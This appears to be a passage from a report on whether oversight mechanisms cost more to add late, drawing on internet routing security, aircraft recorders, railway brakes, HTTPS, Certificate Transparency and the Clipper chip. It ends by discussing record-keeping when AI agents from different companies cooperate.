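In other respects history has not followed the model. Signing has grown gradually for more than a decade, without the collapse or complete adoption seen in the simulation, probably in part because Chan and colleagues gave every network the same threshold, whereas real networks differ greatly in how much trouble adoption causes them. Path signing also had a tenfold advantage in the model, on the assumption that attackers can't eavesdrop on distant networks, but in practice networks have adopted origin checks and not path signing. Either path signing is more than ten times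 as burdensome as origin checks, or network operators don't value its extra protection as the model assumes.

Servillo and colleagues cite work, based on a survey of 100 operators, which found that partial adoption of path checking protects well when networks prefer secure routes and much less well when they prefer short ones. A network can therefore adopt path checking and gain little from it if it ranks short routes above secure ones.

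### Paperwork and other obstacles

Organisations that want to sign sometimes can't, and incentives don't explain why. Testart and Wolff interviewed network engineers, mostly in North America, about trying to adopt RPKI. Some of the worst obstacles arose because their organisations had received their IP addresses long ago.

Many US organisations received addresses before the regional registries existed and have used them without a contract or a fee. To sign ROAs, they must first accept an agreement with ARIN, the North American registry, and some object to its terms. One interviewee's organisation had been negotiating for at least a year. According to ARIN's figures, 12,382 organisations with old addresses have not signed the agreement.

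Others had lost access to their ARIN accounts because the person with the login had left. Some large organisations no longer had a complete list of their own addresses, or of the parts they had passed on to customers. One engineer had to search the organisation's routing tables to work out which addresses it held.

These problems are good evidence that delay makes routing harder to secure. A registry that issued a certificate with every new address block would have had the holder's attention, a current contact and an accurate record. Decades later, the registry has to find the right person, and that person has to reconstruct the record. Regional coverage fits this explanation. Early in 2026, 52.5% of IPv4 routes in ARIN's region were valid, compared with 74.1% in the RIPE NCC's, according to Hermoso's *Asia Pacific RPKI Update*. The regions also differ in other ways, including the quality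 of their registries' tools, so old contracts can't account for the whole gap.

Most of these obstacles are administrative. *ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) estimates that holders could sign 47% of the uncovered IPv4 blocks and 71% of the uncovered IPv6 blocks with minimal technical effort. Just ten organisations could raise worldwide coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6.

A temporary discount has helped. ARIN offered holders of old addresses lower fees if they signed an agreement before the end of 2023. One interviewee who ran a campaign to tell smaller networks about the offer said those networks signed up at 20 times the rate ARIN saw among holders generally.

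The central systems for watching and for signing cost about the same. The RIPE NCC budgeted about €1.16 million for RPKI in 2026, only slightly more than for its route collectors. RPKI costs far more overall because tens of thousands of organisations have to do some of the work themselves, and small ones may have nobody to do it. An interviewee at one network said nobody there could maintain software to connect to ARIN's system, so staff did almost everything by hand.

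Engineers also struggle to convince their managers, because few people notice when filtering stops a false route. One interviewee's board paid attention only after the Federal Communications Commission proposed rules on routing security.

The checking software has also caused problems. Schulmann and colleagues found that one of the four main programs rejected Amazon's records because of an optional field that the standard did not mention. More than 6,000 of Amazon's blocks lost their protection in any network that used the program. Most installations also "fail open", meaning that routers go back to accepting everything if the software stops working. An attacker who can disable the software can therefore get around the check, but operators have good reason to accept that weakness because everyone depends on the system to keep traffic moving.

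### How much the late start explains

The first full design for securing BGP, S-BGP, appeared in 2000, and by 2006, according to Chan and colleagues, no internet provider had adopted it or any of its rivals. Over the same period the collectors built up archives that people still use. The networks were similar in age and size in both efforts, but the efforts differed in how many networks had to act and what happened if something went wrong. One operator could share its routes with a collector without asking anyone else, and a fault would harm nobody's traffic.

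Starting verification earlier would have helped more with address records than with path signing. Registries could have tied addresses to contracts and accurate records from the beginning, which would have prevented many of today's administrative problems. But if computing power was still a major obstacle to path signing in 2011, routers in 1989 could hardly have managed it, and designers who insisted on it might have produced a protocol that nobody used.

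Routing supports the claim that adding enforcement late is harder, but it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from lateness and how much from having so many independent networks. China's rapid progress suggests that the number of separate decisions matters a great deal.

Whether observability is harder to add late depends on who has to cooperate. Recording route announcements was easy even though it started late, which counts against the claim that oversight is easier to install early. But a signed path also records who passed what to whom, and hardly any networks produce one. Like a trace identifier, it breaks for everyone further along if one party fails to pass it on.

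The collectors also benefited because BGP routers repeat announcements to their neighbours, so a volunteer can reveal what distant networks have announced. Many systems don't relay information this way. A stock order, for example, goes only to the firms that handle it. If 1% of brokers had volunteered their records in 2010, the SEC would have learned about those brokers' own orders and very little about anyone else's.

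## How much more does the same equipment cost when it is fitted late?

A longer-running cockpit voice recorder adds at most $5,209 to the cost of a new aircraft. Fitting one to an aircraft already in service costs about $25,000 for the equipment alone, or 4.8 times as much. Both prices come from the US aviation regulator. Comparisons like this are rare, and nobody seems to have made one for the automatic brakes that US railways had to install after 2008. A large study of software projects found little sign that late fixes cost more.

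### Cockpit voice recorders

A cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversations, radio calls and alarms, and overwrites the oldest sound when its memory is full. The first recorders, in 1966, held 30 minutes. By 2008 the US standard was two hours, which is often too short. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet nearly landed on an occupied taxiway in San Francisco, and by the time the airline understood how serious the incident was, the recorder had overwritten the sound from it.

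The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, responded in 2018 by recommending 25-hour recorders for new and existing aircraft. NTSB (2024) listed 14 later investigations that had lost recordings in the same way, including seven of serious runway incursions in 2023 and one of the Alaska Airlines flight that suddenly lost cabin pressure in January 2024.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepted the recommendation only for new aircraft. Its final rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), says a 25-hour recorder costs between almost nothing and $5,209 more than a two-hour one. An owner who retrofits has to buy a whole recorder, which the agency prices at $25,000.

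The 4.8 ratio comes entirely from discarding the old recorder. If the price difference is $5,209, a two-hour recorder costs about $19,800. The buyer of a new aircraft pays $25,000 for a 25-hour recorder. An owner who retrofits has already paid $19,800 and then pays another $25,000, which is 1.8 times what the buyer of the new aircraft pays. If the old recorder was due for replacement anyway, retrofitting adds almost nothing to the cost.

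The ratio is also unstable. If the two kinds of recorder differed in price by only $500, the ratio would be 50, but the owner's loss would rise only from $19,800 to $24,500. The ratio also changed because the FAA adjusted only one of its figures for inflation. Its 2023 proposal used the same $25,000 for a retrofit but a difference of $4,500 for a new aircraft, which gives a ratio of 5.6. The agency later adjusted the $4,500 for inflation but not the $25,000. The loss per aircraft, roughly $20,000 to $25,000, is a better guide than the ratio.

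These prices leave out some costs for both retrofits and new aircraft. In its 2023 proposal, the FAA mentioned labour and time out of service as further retrofit costs but did not estimate them. The NTSB replied that the FAA had itself described the new recorders as easy to swap in, and that airlines could do the work during regular maintenance if given five years. The FAA eventually agreed that this was true of modern aircraft but expected some older ones to need extra parts and labour. For new aircraft, the manufacturer Gulfstream pointed out that it might have to pay to certify its designs with the new recorder. The FAA accepted this but had no data to estimate the cost.

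L3Harris, an equipment maker, said $25,000 was too high because airlines negotiate discounts. A lower price would narrow the gap, but L3Harris hopes to sell recorders, so it has a reason to make the retrofit look cheap.

The FAA and the NTSB had a larger disagreement over how many aircraft would need the retrofit. The FAA counted 23,273, which puts the equipment cost at $582 million. The NTSB counted about 13,500, or about $338 million at the same price per aircraft. The difference is mostly small private jets and cargo aircraft, and it changes the total but not the cost per aircraft.

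Owners could also avoid the retrofit by waiting for old aircraft to retire. The FAA expects about 78% of the current fleet to be replaced within 20 years, which would still leave about 5,200 aircraft with two-hour recorders. The NTSB objected that aircraft can fly for more than 40 years.

Congress partly overruled the FAA with a law of May 2024. For aircraft built after 16 May 2025, it required 25-hour recorders on airline aircraft and on other large passenger types with 30 or more seats. According to FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, a notice to operators from August 2026, existing aircraft in these groups must comply by 16 May 2030. Other new aircraft that need a voice recorder come under the rule in February 2027 or February 2029, depending on weight. Older aircraft outside the groups named in the law can keep their two-hour recorders.

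The FAA's forecast implies that about 1,500 aircraft needing a recorder will be built each year. If all of them were built with two-hour recorders and later had to switch to 25-hour ones, each year of delay would add about $30 million to equipment costs. The true figure is lower, because European rules have required 25-hour recorders on large new aircraft since 2021 and many US aircraft already have them.

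This cost should not be counted from 1966, because nobody could have bought a 25-hour recorder for an airliner then. The right recording length was also uncertain until recently. European regulators proposed 15 hours in 2013 and changed this to 25 two years later, after hearing comments. If they had enforced their first proposal at once, some airlines might have had to pay twice.

### Flight data recorders

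Aircraft also carry a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. In March 1991 a Boeing 737 crashed near Colorado Springs and killed all 25 people on board. Another crashed near Pittsburgh a few years later. The NTSB found that neither recorder had stored enough data about the aircraft's motion and control surfaces to explain the crash.

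The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) required airlines to record more flight data. It gave them four years to upgrade existing aircraft, at an estimated cost of $316 million after discounting. For jets, the undiscounted cost was $308.9 million, including $70.1 million in income airlines would lose while aircraft were out of service.

Airlines and manufacturers sent the agency their own estimates for particular aircraft:

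| Aircraft | Who made the estimate | Cost per aircraft | Work or time out of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATR 72 | Manufacturer | $30,000 | 20 hours of labour |
| ATR 72 and Saab 340 | Piedmont, an airline | About $100,000 | Not given |
| Embraer 120 | Comair, an airline | $51,450 | 6 days |
| BAe 146 | Manufacturer | $110,000 | 1,200 hours of labour, 2.5 weeks |
| Canadair regional jet | Comair | $136,600 | 6 days |

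Piedmont's figure for the ATR 72 was more than three times the manufacturer's. Embraer's estimates for its own aircraft were also well below Comair's. The airlines were arguing against the retrofit and had reason to choose high figures, while a manufacturer might prefer not to make its aircraft look expensive to own. Even so, the labour figures vary enough to suggest real differences between designs.

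None of these estimates gives a ratio, because the cost of building the same recording equipment into new aircraft is missing. The FAA found the airlines' figures for new aircraft so incomplete that they were essentially unusable. The NTSB thought new aircraft could record most of the required measurements at little cost, which would imply a high ratio, but it gave no price.

A ratio would be hard to interpret anyway, because the rule required less of old aircraft. New ones had to record 57 kinds of measurement within three years and 88 within five. The oldest group, which recorded 11, had to reach only 17 or 18. These aircraft lacked a data acquisition unit, which gathers signals from around the aircraft and passes them to the recorder. The NTSB wanted airlines to add one, at about $50,000 per aircraft, partly to make later additions easier, but the FAA decided the benefit was too small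 for old aircraft.

The FAA also exempted some of the aircraft that were hardest to retrofit. An operator of the Twin Otter, a small propeller aircraft designed without a data recorder, said that redesign and recertification would cost more than $130,000, and the FAA excused the type. It excused other models because a retrofit would be "cost prohibitive" (FAA 2003). The average cost of the retrofits that went ahead is therefore lower than it would have been if every aircraft had been brought up to the standard for new ones.

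Similarly, when the FAA returned to the 737's rudder, it proposed extra measurements for every 737, but its *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008) applied only to those built after 18 August 2000.

The cost of the 1997 retrofit depended on how quickly it had to be done. The NTSB wanted it finished in two years and had argued since 1995 that public safety outweighed the cost. The FAA calculated that a two-year deadline would add as much as $170.6 million, or 54% of the four-year cost. With four years, airlines could do most of the work during major overhauls, when the aircraft were already taken apart in a suitable workshop. A retrofit that starts late but allows plenty of time may therefore cost less than one that starts slightly earlier with a short deadline, though investigators would have to work with poorer records in the meantime.

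Researchers at West Virginia University proposed a much cheaper alternative, in which a neural network would reconstruct most of the missing measurements from the 11 that old recorders already stored. This would have cost $800 to $1,000 per aircraft. The NTSB insisted on direct measurements because it had found in earlier investigations that derived data could contain too many variables to establish a cause. A reconstruction is also least reliable when an aircraft behaves in a way nobody has seen before, which is when investigators most need the data.

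### Automatic brakes on the railways

Positive train control stops a train if its driver passes a red signal, goes too fast or enters a closed section of track, so it is a form of enforcement rather than observability. Congress required it on the main US passenger lines and many freight lines in October 2008, a month after a commuter train ran a red signal at Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people.

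In 2010 the Federal Railroad Administration estimated that the system would cost between about $9.5 billion and $13.2 billion over 20 years, depending on the discount rate. The freight railways' trade association later put its largest members' installation spending at more than $10 billion. We can't tell from these figures whether the system went over the estimate, because the estimate also covered passenger railways and two decades of maintenance.

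The railways were supposed to finish by the end of 2015. As that date approached, Congress extended the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railways that had made enough progress. The system was working on all of the roughly 57,500 miles of required track in December 2020, five years after the original deadline.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, had warned in 2013 that most railways would miss the first deadline. Some components were still being developed, and the railways then had to integrate and test them. Locomotives also had to work on other companies' tracks, so the railways needed compatible equipment. Under an earlier law, the railways would have faced the same technical problems, perhaps in a worse form, because radio and satellite positioning were less advanced.

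As with telephone switches, the cost of the same system in a new network is unknown. A new railway would also have to buy the onboard computers, trackside radios and control software, so only part of the $10 billion can be the extra cost of starting late. The missed deadlines are little help in estimating that part.

### Software

Programmers have long believed that a mistake costs far more to fix late than early. This belief comes largely from Barry Boehm, who collected data from companies such as IBM and the defence contractor TRW. In *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), he reported that fixing an error in a large system's requirements could cost up to 100 times as much after delivery as at the start. For small projects the ratio was nearer 5, a figure he repeated for small, non-critical systems in a 2001 article with Victor Basili.

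*Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) tested the belief using records from 171 software projects carried out between 2006 and 2014. The teams followed the Team Software Process, in which developers log each defect, the stages at which it was introduced and removed, and the time the fix took. The researchers could therefore compare defects introduced at the same stage but removed at different ones.

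The researchers found no consistent or substantial increase in the time needed for a fix as the gap between stages grew, whereas the old belief predicted a steep one. They suggested that better tools and methods might have reduced the effect since Boehm collected his data, or that it might occur only in some kinds of project.

The teams had all trained in one unusually disciplined method, which may have kept late mistakes small. The logs also record only the developers' time, so they omit what customers lose during an outage or spend on installing a new version. The study covers fixing defects, but adding an audit trail means adding a capability. Adding a line to a log may take minutes at any stage, while carrying a new label through a program that has no place for it could mean changing hundreds of functions. The study doesn't measure how much harder that becomes with time.

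The 171 projects are good evidence against assuming a ratio of 100, or any other fixed multiple, for software in general, but they don't establish that observability costs the same to add late as early.

### What makes a late fit expensive

The aircraft cases suggest that cost depends more on what engineers have to disturb than on the system's age. Replacing a recorder that slides into a standard rack costs the price of the discarded unit and perhaps a few hours' labour. Adding sensors to the control surfaces can require opening up the aircraft, running wires and grounding it for days. If the aircraft type is out of production, someone may also have to redo the engineering and have it certified again.

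All of these costs are higher where equipment is scattered or hard to reach, a safety authority must approve each change, or an idle machine loses money every hour. The ratio of 4.8 comes from an easy case, since it includes no labour, certification or downtime. Harder retrofits may well have higher ratios, but the available estimates for them cover only the late cost.

Fitting oversight late could cost about the same as fitting it early when the operator can update the software overnight, especially now that AI can rewrite large programs quickly. It can cost more in a medical device or an aircraft, where even a change of a few lines may need approval and a visit to every machine.

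Designers can also lower the ratio of late to early cost by leaving room for later additions. The data acquisition unit that the NTSB wanted in old aircraft would have cost $50,000 and recorded nothing by itself, but it would have left room for measurements investigators had not yet thought of, as spare fields do in a record format.

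## Which cases go against the claim?

Most websites adopted encryption well over a decade after the technology was ready. Browser makers also imposed a public record of website certificates long after people had come to depend on them. Both changes still reached almost the whole web, while several requirements that governments or engineers introduced early achieved little. Timing explains these outcomes less well than whether someone able to enforce the change backed it and whether the required technology worked well.

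### Encrypting the web late

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It provides security rather than oversight, and makes traffic harder for outsiders to observe. But it had to spread through millions of independently run websites, so it is a good test of whether a late change has to be slow and expensive.

The technical standards for HTTPS were complete by 2000. Yet *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that half of the top websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in February 2017. Most smaller sites didn't support encryption at all.

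To use HTTPS, a site needs a certificate from a *certificate authority*, an organisation that browsers trust to confirm who controls a web address. Let's Encrypt, an authority that opened in 2015, removed the old expense and difficulty by giving certificates away and letting a site's own software request and renew them. It issued its hundred-millionth certificate in June 2017 and its billionth in 2020, according to ISRG (2025), the nonprofit that runs it. In January 2026, 60.7% of all websites used Let's Encrypt, according to W3Techs' *Comparison of the usage statistics of Let's Encrypt for websites* (2026).

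Browsers added to the pressure on sites to encrypt. In early 2017, Chrome and Firefox began warning people against typing passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. Chrome later marked every unencrypted page "Not Secure". Since October 2026, Chrome has asked users for permission before connecting to an unencrypted public site (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*, 2026).

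In June 2015, the US government ordered its agencies to switch to HTTPS. The Office of Management and Budget's *The HTTPS-Only Standard* required it on new federal sites from launch and on existing ones by the end of 2016.

Chrome's figures, which Thompson, Acer and colleagues published in *HTTPS by default* (2025), show how quickly encryption spread after 2015:

| Date | What was measured | Share using HTTPS |
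|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pages opened in Chrome | 30% to 45% |
| February 2017 | Top websites, by default | About 50% |
| About 2020 | Pages opened in Firefox, worldwide | About 80% |
| About 2020 | Pages opened in Chrome | 95% to 99% |
| 2025 | Pages on public sites opened in Chrome for Windows | 98% |

The initial level of web encryption is uncertain. ISRG's anniversary article gives a figure of fewer than 30% of connections, whereas ISRG's annual report (2025) gives 39% of page loads. By either figure, encryption spread more in five years than in the previous fifteen.

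It is harder to say which of the three measures mattered most. Let's Encrypt can't have started the growth, because Chrome's figures were already rising in 2014. Many large sites had switched after the public learned of widespread surveillance, and these account for a big share of the pages people open. Small sites had more to gain from free certificates, so Let's Encrypt probably did the most to get them to switch.

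The federal order clearly worked within the government. *Mission Accomplished?* (Gasser, Scheitle and colleagues, 2017) lists HSTS, a setting that tells browsers to use only encrypted connections, among the protections that security engineers had recently added to the web. The share of main federal domains using it rose from 2% to 43% in 18 months, according to 18F (2017), a government technology team. Among a million popular websites, the share was about 3% in October 2016. 18F had helped agencies make the switch, so it had an interest in calling the policy a success, but the gap is large. Still, the order covered only about 1,000 main domains, too few to explain what happened on the rest of the web.

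The browsers' power also had limits. DeBlasio and colleagues say that while much of the web was unencrypted, a label was the strongest warning Chrome could give without spoiling the experience of using the browser. Chrome could require users' permission before opening unencrypted sites in 2026 only because so few of those sites remained. In a trial the year before, the median user saw less than one warning a week. Even a control point may be unable to block something nearly everyone depends on, so it has to increase the pressure gradually.

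Starting late made encryption harder to add in one respect. The Office of Management and Budget warned that an existing site might load images and programs from unencrypted addresses, which browsers would block once the site itself used HTTPS. Finding and replacing these could take longer than any other part of the job, and a new site could avoid most of that work. But the office also said that modern computers could handle encryption with little loss of speed, which was less true in the 1990s. Free automatic certificates didn't exist then either, so a 1996 rule requiring every site to buy a certificate might have kept many hobbyists off the web.

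Twenty years of unencrypted web traffic also did harm, and nobody seems to have estimated the total. HTTPS is therefore good evidence that a late change can succeed, but weaker evidence that waiting was cheaper overall.

### A public record of every certificate

Certificates were also vulnerable because browsers trusted dozens of certificate authorities, any of which could issue a certificate for any website. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's domains. Somebody used the Google certificate to spy on Gmail users in Iran for weeks before anyone noticed.

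Certificate Transparency makes such certificates visible. When a bakery asks an authority for a certificate, the authority sends the details to public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to record the certificate, and the authority normally puts the timestamps in the finished certificate. When a customer visits the bakery's website, the browser checks for timestamps, usually from two logs, and refuses to connect if they are missing.

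Anyone can search the logs, as Böck explains in *Certificate Transparency logging is now mandatory*, so the bakery can check whether another authority has issued a certificate in its name. The logs are append-only, so their operators can add entries but can't secretly change or delete them. Each log publishes a signed code calculated from all its entries, and altering an old entry would change the code.

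The logs can't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate. They let people see which certificates have been issued, but the record is complete only because browsers require certificates to be logged. Without that requirement, an intruder could leave a false certificate out of the logs.

Google phased in enforcement of certificate logging in Chrome, according to Google's *Certificate Transparency*. From January 2015, certificates that involved extra identity checks lost their special status in the browser if the issuing authority hadn't logged them. In June 2016, Chrome began requiring logging for all new certificates from Symantec, a large authority that had issued certificates for Google's domains without permission.

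According to Google's *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, the company then gave the industry six months more than planned before extending the rule to every new publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. Ristić noted in *Certificate Transparency Compliance Monitoring* (2018) that the first version of Chrome to enforce this was due that July.

Firefox began enforcing Certificate Transparency on desktop computers in February 2025, after Chrome and Safari. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, told website operators that they should not need to change anything if their sites already worked in those two browsers. MDN's *Certificate Transparency* says that Firefox for Android now has the same rule. Once the first browsers had made the certificate authorities comply, later ones could add the check with little extra work for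 anyone else.

Chrome's rule took effect seven years after the DigiNotar breach, when HTTPS was already load-bearing. Two features of certificates made this late form of observability manageable:

- A few dozen authorities had to change their systems, whereas millions of website owners could mostly carry on as before.
- Chrome exempted certificates that authorities had issued before the deadline, but these expired within a little over three years, whereas the exemption for old telephone switches had no end date.

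Logging does have running costs. ISRG operates some of the logs and has had to redesign them to keep up with the number of certificates.

The logs turned out to have other uses. Mozilla uses them to help compile a compact list of cancelled certificates, which Firefox now downloads every 12 hours (*CRLite*, 2025).

The logs proved useful again in October 2026, when a researcher reported that eMudhra, an Indian authority, had generated eight of its secret keys with almost no randomness. Anyone could work out the keys and impersonate any website. Mozilla blocked the affected certificates in Firefox in under three hours, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), Chrome's users didn't need to update or restart their browsers either. After DigiNotar,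 browser makers had relied largely on software updates to block bad certificates. Late control had become easier with time, contrary to the claim.

A month later, Google decided to stop trusting new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root certificate without breaking existing websites. Google's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* says Chrome would keep accepting certificates with a log timestamp up to 16 November and reject later ones. An authority could put a false date on a certificate, but it can't forge a timestamp from an independent log.

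The browser makers don't report that anyone found the weak keys through the logs, so this is evidence that the logs helped with the response, but not evidence that they helped with detection.

### Two upgrades without a control point

The Domain Name System translates a web address into a computer's numerical address. DNSSEC, a set of extensions that took its present form in 2005, adds signatures so that computers can recognise false answers. Bucknall and colleagues put its adoption below 10%, partly because of collective action problems. A domain owner gains little from signing unless the services that look up addresses check the signatures, and major browsers don't reject unsigned domains.

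The US government ordered its agencies to adopt DNSSEC in 2008, seven years before its HTTPS order. The rest of the internet did not follow, so a federal mandate is not enough by itself to change an industry.

IPv6, the newer addressing system, still reaches only about half of internet users. A browser maker can't speed up adoption by rejecting old addresses, because users would lose access to much of the web, and many couldn't switch until their internet providers did.

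HTTPS may have spread mainly because each site benefited from switching, whatever other sites did, with pressure from browsers secondary. Browsers had supported HTTPS since the 1990s, so a site that switched protected its visitors immediately. Early adopters of DNSSEC and IPv6 gained much less.

Certificate Transparency helps separate the two explanations. Certificate authorities gained little by logging their certificates and risked exposing their own mistakes, but they complied once Chrome required it. A control point can therefore succeed even when those who must do the work have little reason to volunteer. For HTTPS, both explanations probably apply.

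### Government mandates for OSI

In the 1980s, governments backed a set of network standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). The European Community endorsed it, and from 1990 US federal agencies had to ask for it when they bought new network equipment. Large manufacturers, including IBM, also supported it.

OSI lost to TCP/IP, which ARPANET was already using. According to Bucknall and colleagues, national delegations wrote OSI's specifications in full before working versions existed, and their compromises made the standards extremely complex. The engineers behind TCP/IP expected proposals to come with working software. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were arranging their own work by email over TCP/IP. The mandates to use OSI faded in both the United States and Europe.

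Governments chose OSI as a standard before engineers had shown that it worked well, and agencies that bought OSI equipment spent money on a system that never became load-bearing. OSI was meant to make computers compatible, not to provide oversight, but an oversight requirement could fail in the same way.

The OSI case also partly supports the claim, because TCP/IP already had a growing installed base that even governments and IBM together could not displace. OSI came before the commercial internet but after TCP/IP. Its poor design and TCP/IP's head start both contributed to its failure, and we can't tell which mattered more.

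Some of the work survived. The format of the certificates that websites use for HTTPS comes from the OSI project.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let the government decrypt them. Few people had encrypted telephones at the time. The administration hoped its own purchases would establish the chip before other products spread, though it never made the chip compulsory.

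Each chip had a secret key, and the government kept a copy split between two agencies. At the start of a call, the chip encrypted that call's key with its secret key and sent it in a block of data with the chip's serial number. Police with a court order could use the serial number to get both halves of the secret key and then decrypt the call.

A user could not leave the block out, because the chip at the other end would not work without a valid one. But the validity check was only 16 bits long, so one random block in 65,536 would pass. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could generate random blocks until one passed. The call would still be encrypted, but the police would find nothing useful in the block.

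Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry had opposed the chip from the start. The government kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts couldn't check it properly, and many people didn't want officials to hold their keys. Few customers outside the government bought the chip, and by about 1996 the plan had effectively failed.

The Clipper chip was politically difficult to introduce despite its early start. Opponents organised before there was any installed base to defend, because they objected to giving the government access at all. Break-ins at telephone companies have since shown that intruders also value such access.

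The early start did limit the damage from the flaw. The check was built into hardware, so correcting it in millions of telephones would have meant replacing their chips, but Blaze found the problem while there were few to replace. This is a good argument for testing a design early on a small scale, but not for requiring it everywhere.

### An optional signal in QUIC

QUIC, a newer protocol for carrying web traffic, became an internet standard in 2021. Network operators used to measure delays by reading information in the older protocol, TCP, but QUIC encrypts most of that information. Its designers therefore included the *spin bit*, a single unencrypted bit that lets an operator measure delay without reading anything else.

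The server sends back the latest value of the bit it received from the user's computer, and the user's computer replies with the opposite value. The bit changes once per round trip, so an operator watching the traffic can measure the round-trip time by timing the changes.

Either end of a connection can switch the signal off. Even a computer that supports it has to disable it on at least one connection in 16, so that connections without it are common enough not to look suspicious.

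Kunze, Sander and Wehrle (2023), in *Does It Spin?*, tested more than 200 million web domains. In May 2023 about 10% of the domains that supported QUIC used the spin bit. The results for .com, .net and .org domains varied greatly by hosting company:

| Company | QUIC connections in the test | Connections with spin bit activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | 11.48 million | 0% |
| Google | 6.16 million | 0.1% |
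| Hostinger | 1.55 million | 51.9% |
| All others | 3.61 million | 50% |

Cloudflare and Google handled more than three-quarters of these connections and almost never used the signal. About half of the connections handled by all other companies combined showed it. Most of that support came from the LiteSpeed web server, so the settings chosen by a few companies determined most of the result.

The measurements were often poor too. The spin bit estimated delay accurately for 30.5% of the connections that used it and greatly overestimated the delay for another 51.7%. The signal includes the time a server spends preparing its reply, which can make the network look slower than it is. Engineers had proposed extra bits to make the measurements more reliable, but the final standard did not include them.

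Spin bit activity appeared on about 11% of the connections in the table. If 30.5% of those gave accurate readings, an operator could measure delay well on only 3% or 4% of connections. The test didn't weight websites by popularity, so the share for real traffic could be quite different.

The spin bit was in the standard from the beginning and took very little work to include. Its coverage was low mainly because network operators wanted the information but website hosts controlled the signal. Hosts had little to gain from providing it, and the standard let them refuse. The accuracy problem is separate and would have remained even if every host had taken part.

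The signal still gave operators some information that encryption would otherwise have hidden, and a host that has it switched off can switch it on later without a new protocol.

### When late is affordable and early is wasted

HTTPS, Certificate Transparency, DNSSEC and IPv6 all had to spread through an internet that people already relied on, so lateness alone can't explain why their results differed so much. The spin bit was early and still failed to reach most connections, because the companies serving those connections left it off. These cases make control points a serious alternative to timing as an explanation, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to measure how much each factor matters.

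Adding oversight late is most likely to be practical if a control point can reject those who don't comply and its owner is willing to do so. It also helps if only a few organisations have to make changes or software can make them automatically, and if anything exempt from the rule expires soon. Without a control point, a late change can still spread if each party benefits from adopting it alone. For example, signing internet routes became more attractive once large carriers began to reject false routes.

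An early requirement is likely to be wasted if nobody has tested the design in real use, or if the system it applies to loses to a rival. It may also achieve little if the parties expected to supply the information gain nothing by doing so and can opt out. Making participation compulsory would solve only the last problem.

The owner of a control point can act very quickly. On 3 December 2026, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities that use a common type of key from 15 March 2027. Affected websites have just over three months to replace their certificates before Chrome starts showing visitors a full-page warning.

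Planners can't count on the owner of a control point to cooperate. A handful of browsers carried most web traffic throughout the 2000s, and any of their makers could have started warning people about unencrypted pages, but they didn't do so on a large scale until 2017. Google later used Chrome to force the whole industry to log certificates, yet its own servers hardly ever sent the spin bit, which lets network operators measure delay. Anyone who postpones oversight because a control point exists is relying on its owner to support that oversight years later.

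## What can be observed when AI agents communicate, and how much depends on it?

When AI agents run by different companies work together, each company can record its own part of the job. The two main agent protocols, MCP and A2A, describe a common label for joining those records, but neither requires it. Developers have built thousands of connections between agents and tools. There is less evidence on how often one company's agents deal with another's, and most of it comes from the protocols' supporters.

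### One order through three agents

Suppose a school asks its buying agent for 30 desk lamps. The buying agent, which a software company runs, sends the order to a shop's agent through A2A. The shop's agent checks the stock database through MCP, takes payment and asks a courier's agent to arrange delivery. The next day 300 lamps arrive, because the shop sells them in boxes of ten and one of the agents ordered 30 boxes.

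| Company | What its own records can show | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | The school's request, the buying agent's steps, the message to the shop and the reply | How the shop's agent interpreted the message |
| Shop | The buying agent's message, the stock check, the payment and the request to the courier | What the school originally asked for |
| Courier | A request to deliver 30 boxes | How many lamps the school wanted, or that an agent ordered them |

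If the message to the shop was "30 of item 4471", the software company and the shop can each blame the other. To settle the argument, someone has to combine their records.

The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A's basic record is a task, which has an ID, a state, a history and the results of the work. But the shop's request to the courier is a separate task between different parties, so the courier's record doesn't have to mention the school's order.

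The protocol also leaves out what happens inside each agent. The A2A specification calls this "opaque execution", meaning that agents can work together without sharing their plans or tools. According to the documentation for tRPC, a software framework, A2A therefore doesn't transmit a remote agent's tool calls or reasoning steps, although some users want them for debugging and auditing. The shop has good reason to keep them private, since they might reveal what it pays its suppliers.

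With a shared trace identifier, an investigator could find every record of the lamp order at all three companies. These would include the stock check, where "30" became 30 boxes, but only if the shop had kept that record and agreed to release it.

An agent identifier would show which agents took part. In A2A, each agent that accepts work publishes an *agent card* describing what it can do and how to reach it. A2A's first stable version, released in March 2026, set out exact steps for signing a card and checking the signature, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A valid signature shows that the card came from the holder of a particular key and is unaltered, but not that the agent is competent. The shop needs another way to identify the buying agent, because the card describes the agent that receives the work.

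A *tamper-evident log* would stop the shop from secretly changing its records after the school complained. Changing an old entry would change a code calculated from the entries, as in the public logs of website certificates. The shop could recalculate the code to hide the change, unless it had already given a copy of the original code to an outsider, such as the courier. It could also write a false entry in the first place, although the software company's copy of the same message might contradict it.

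### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

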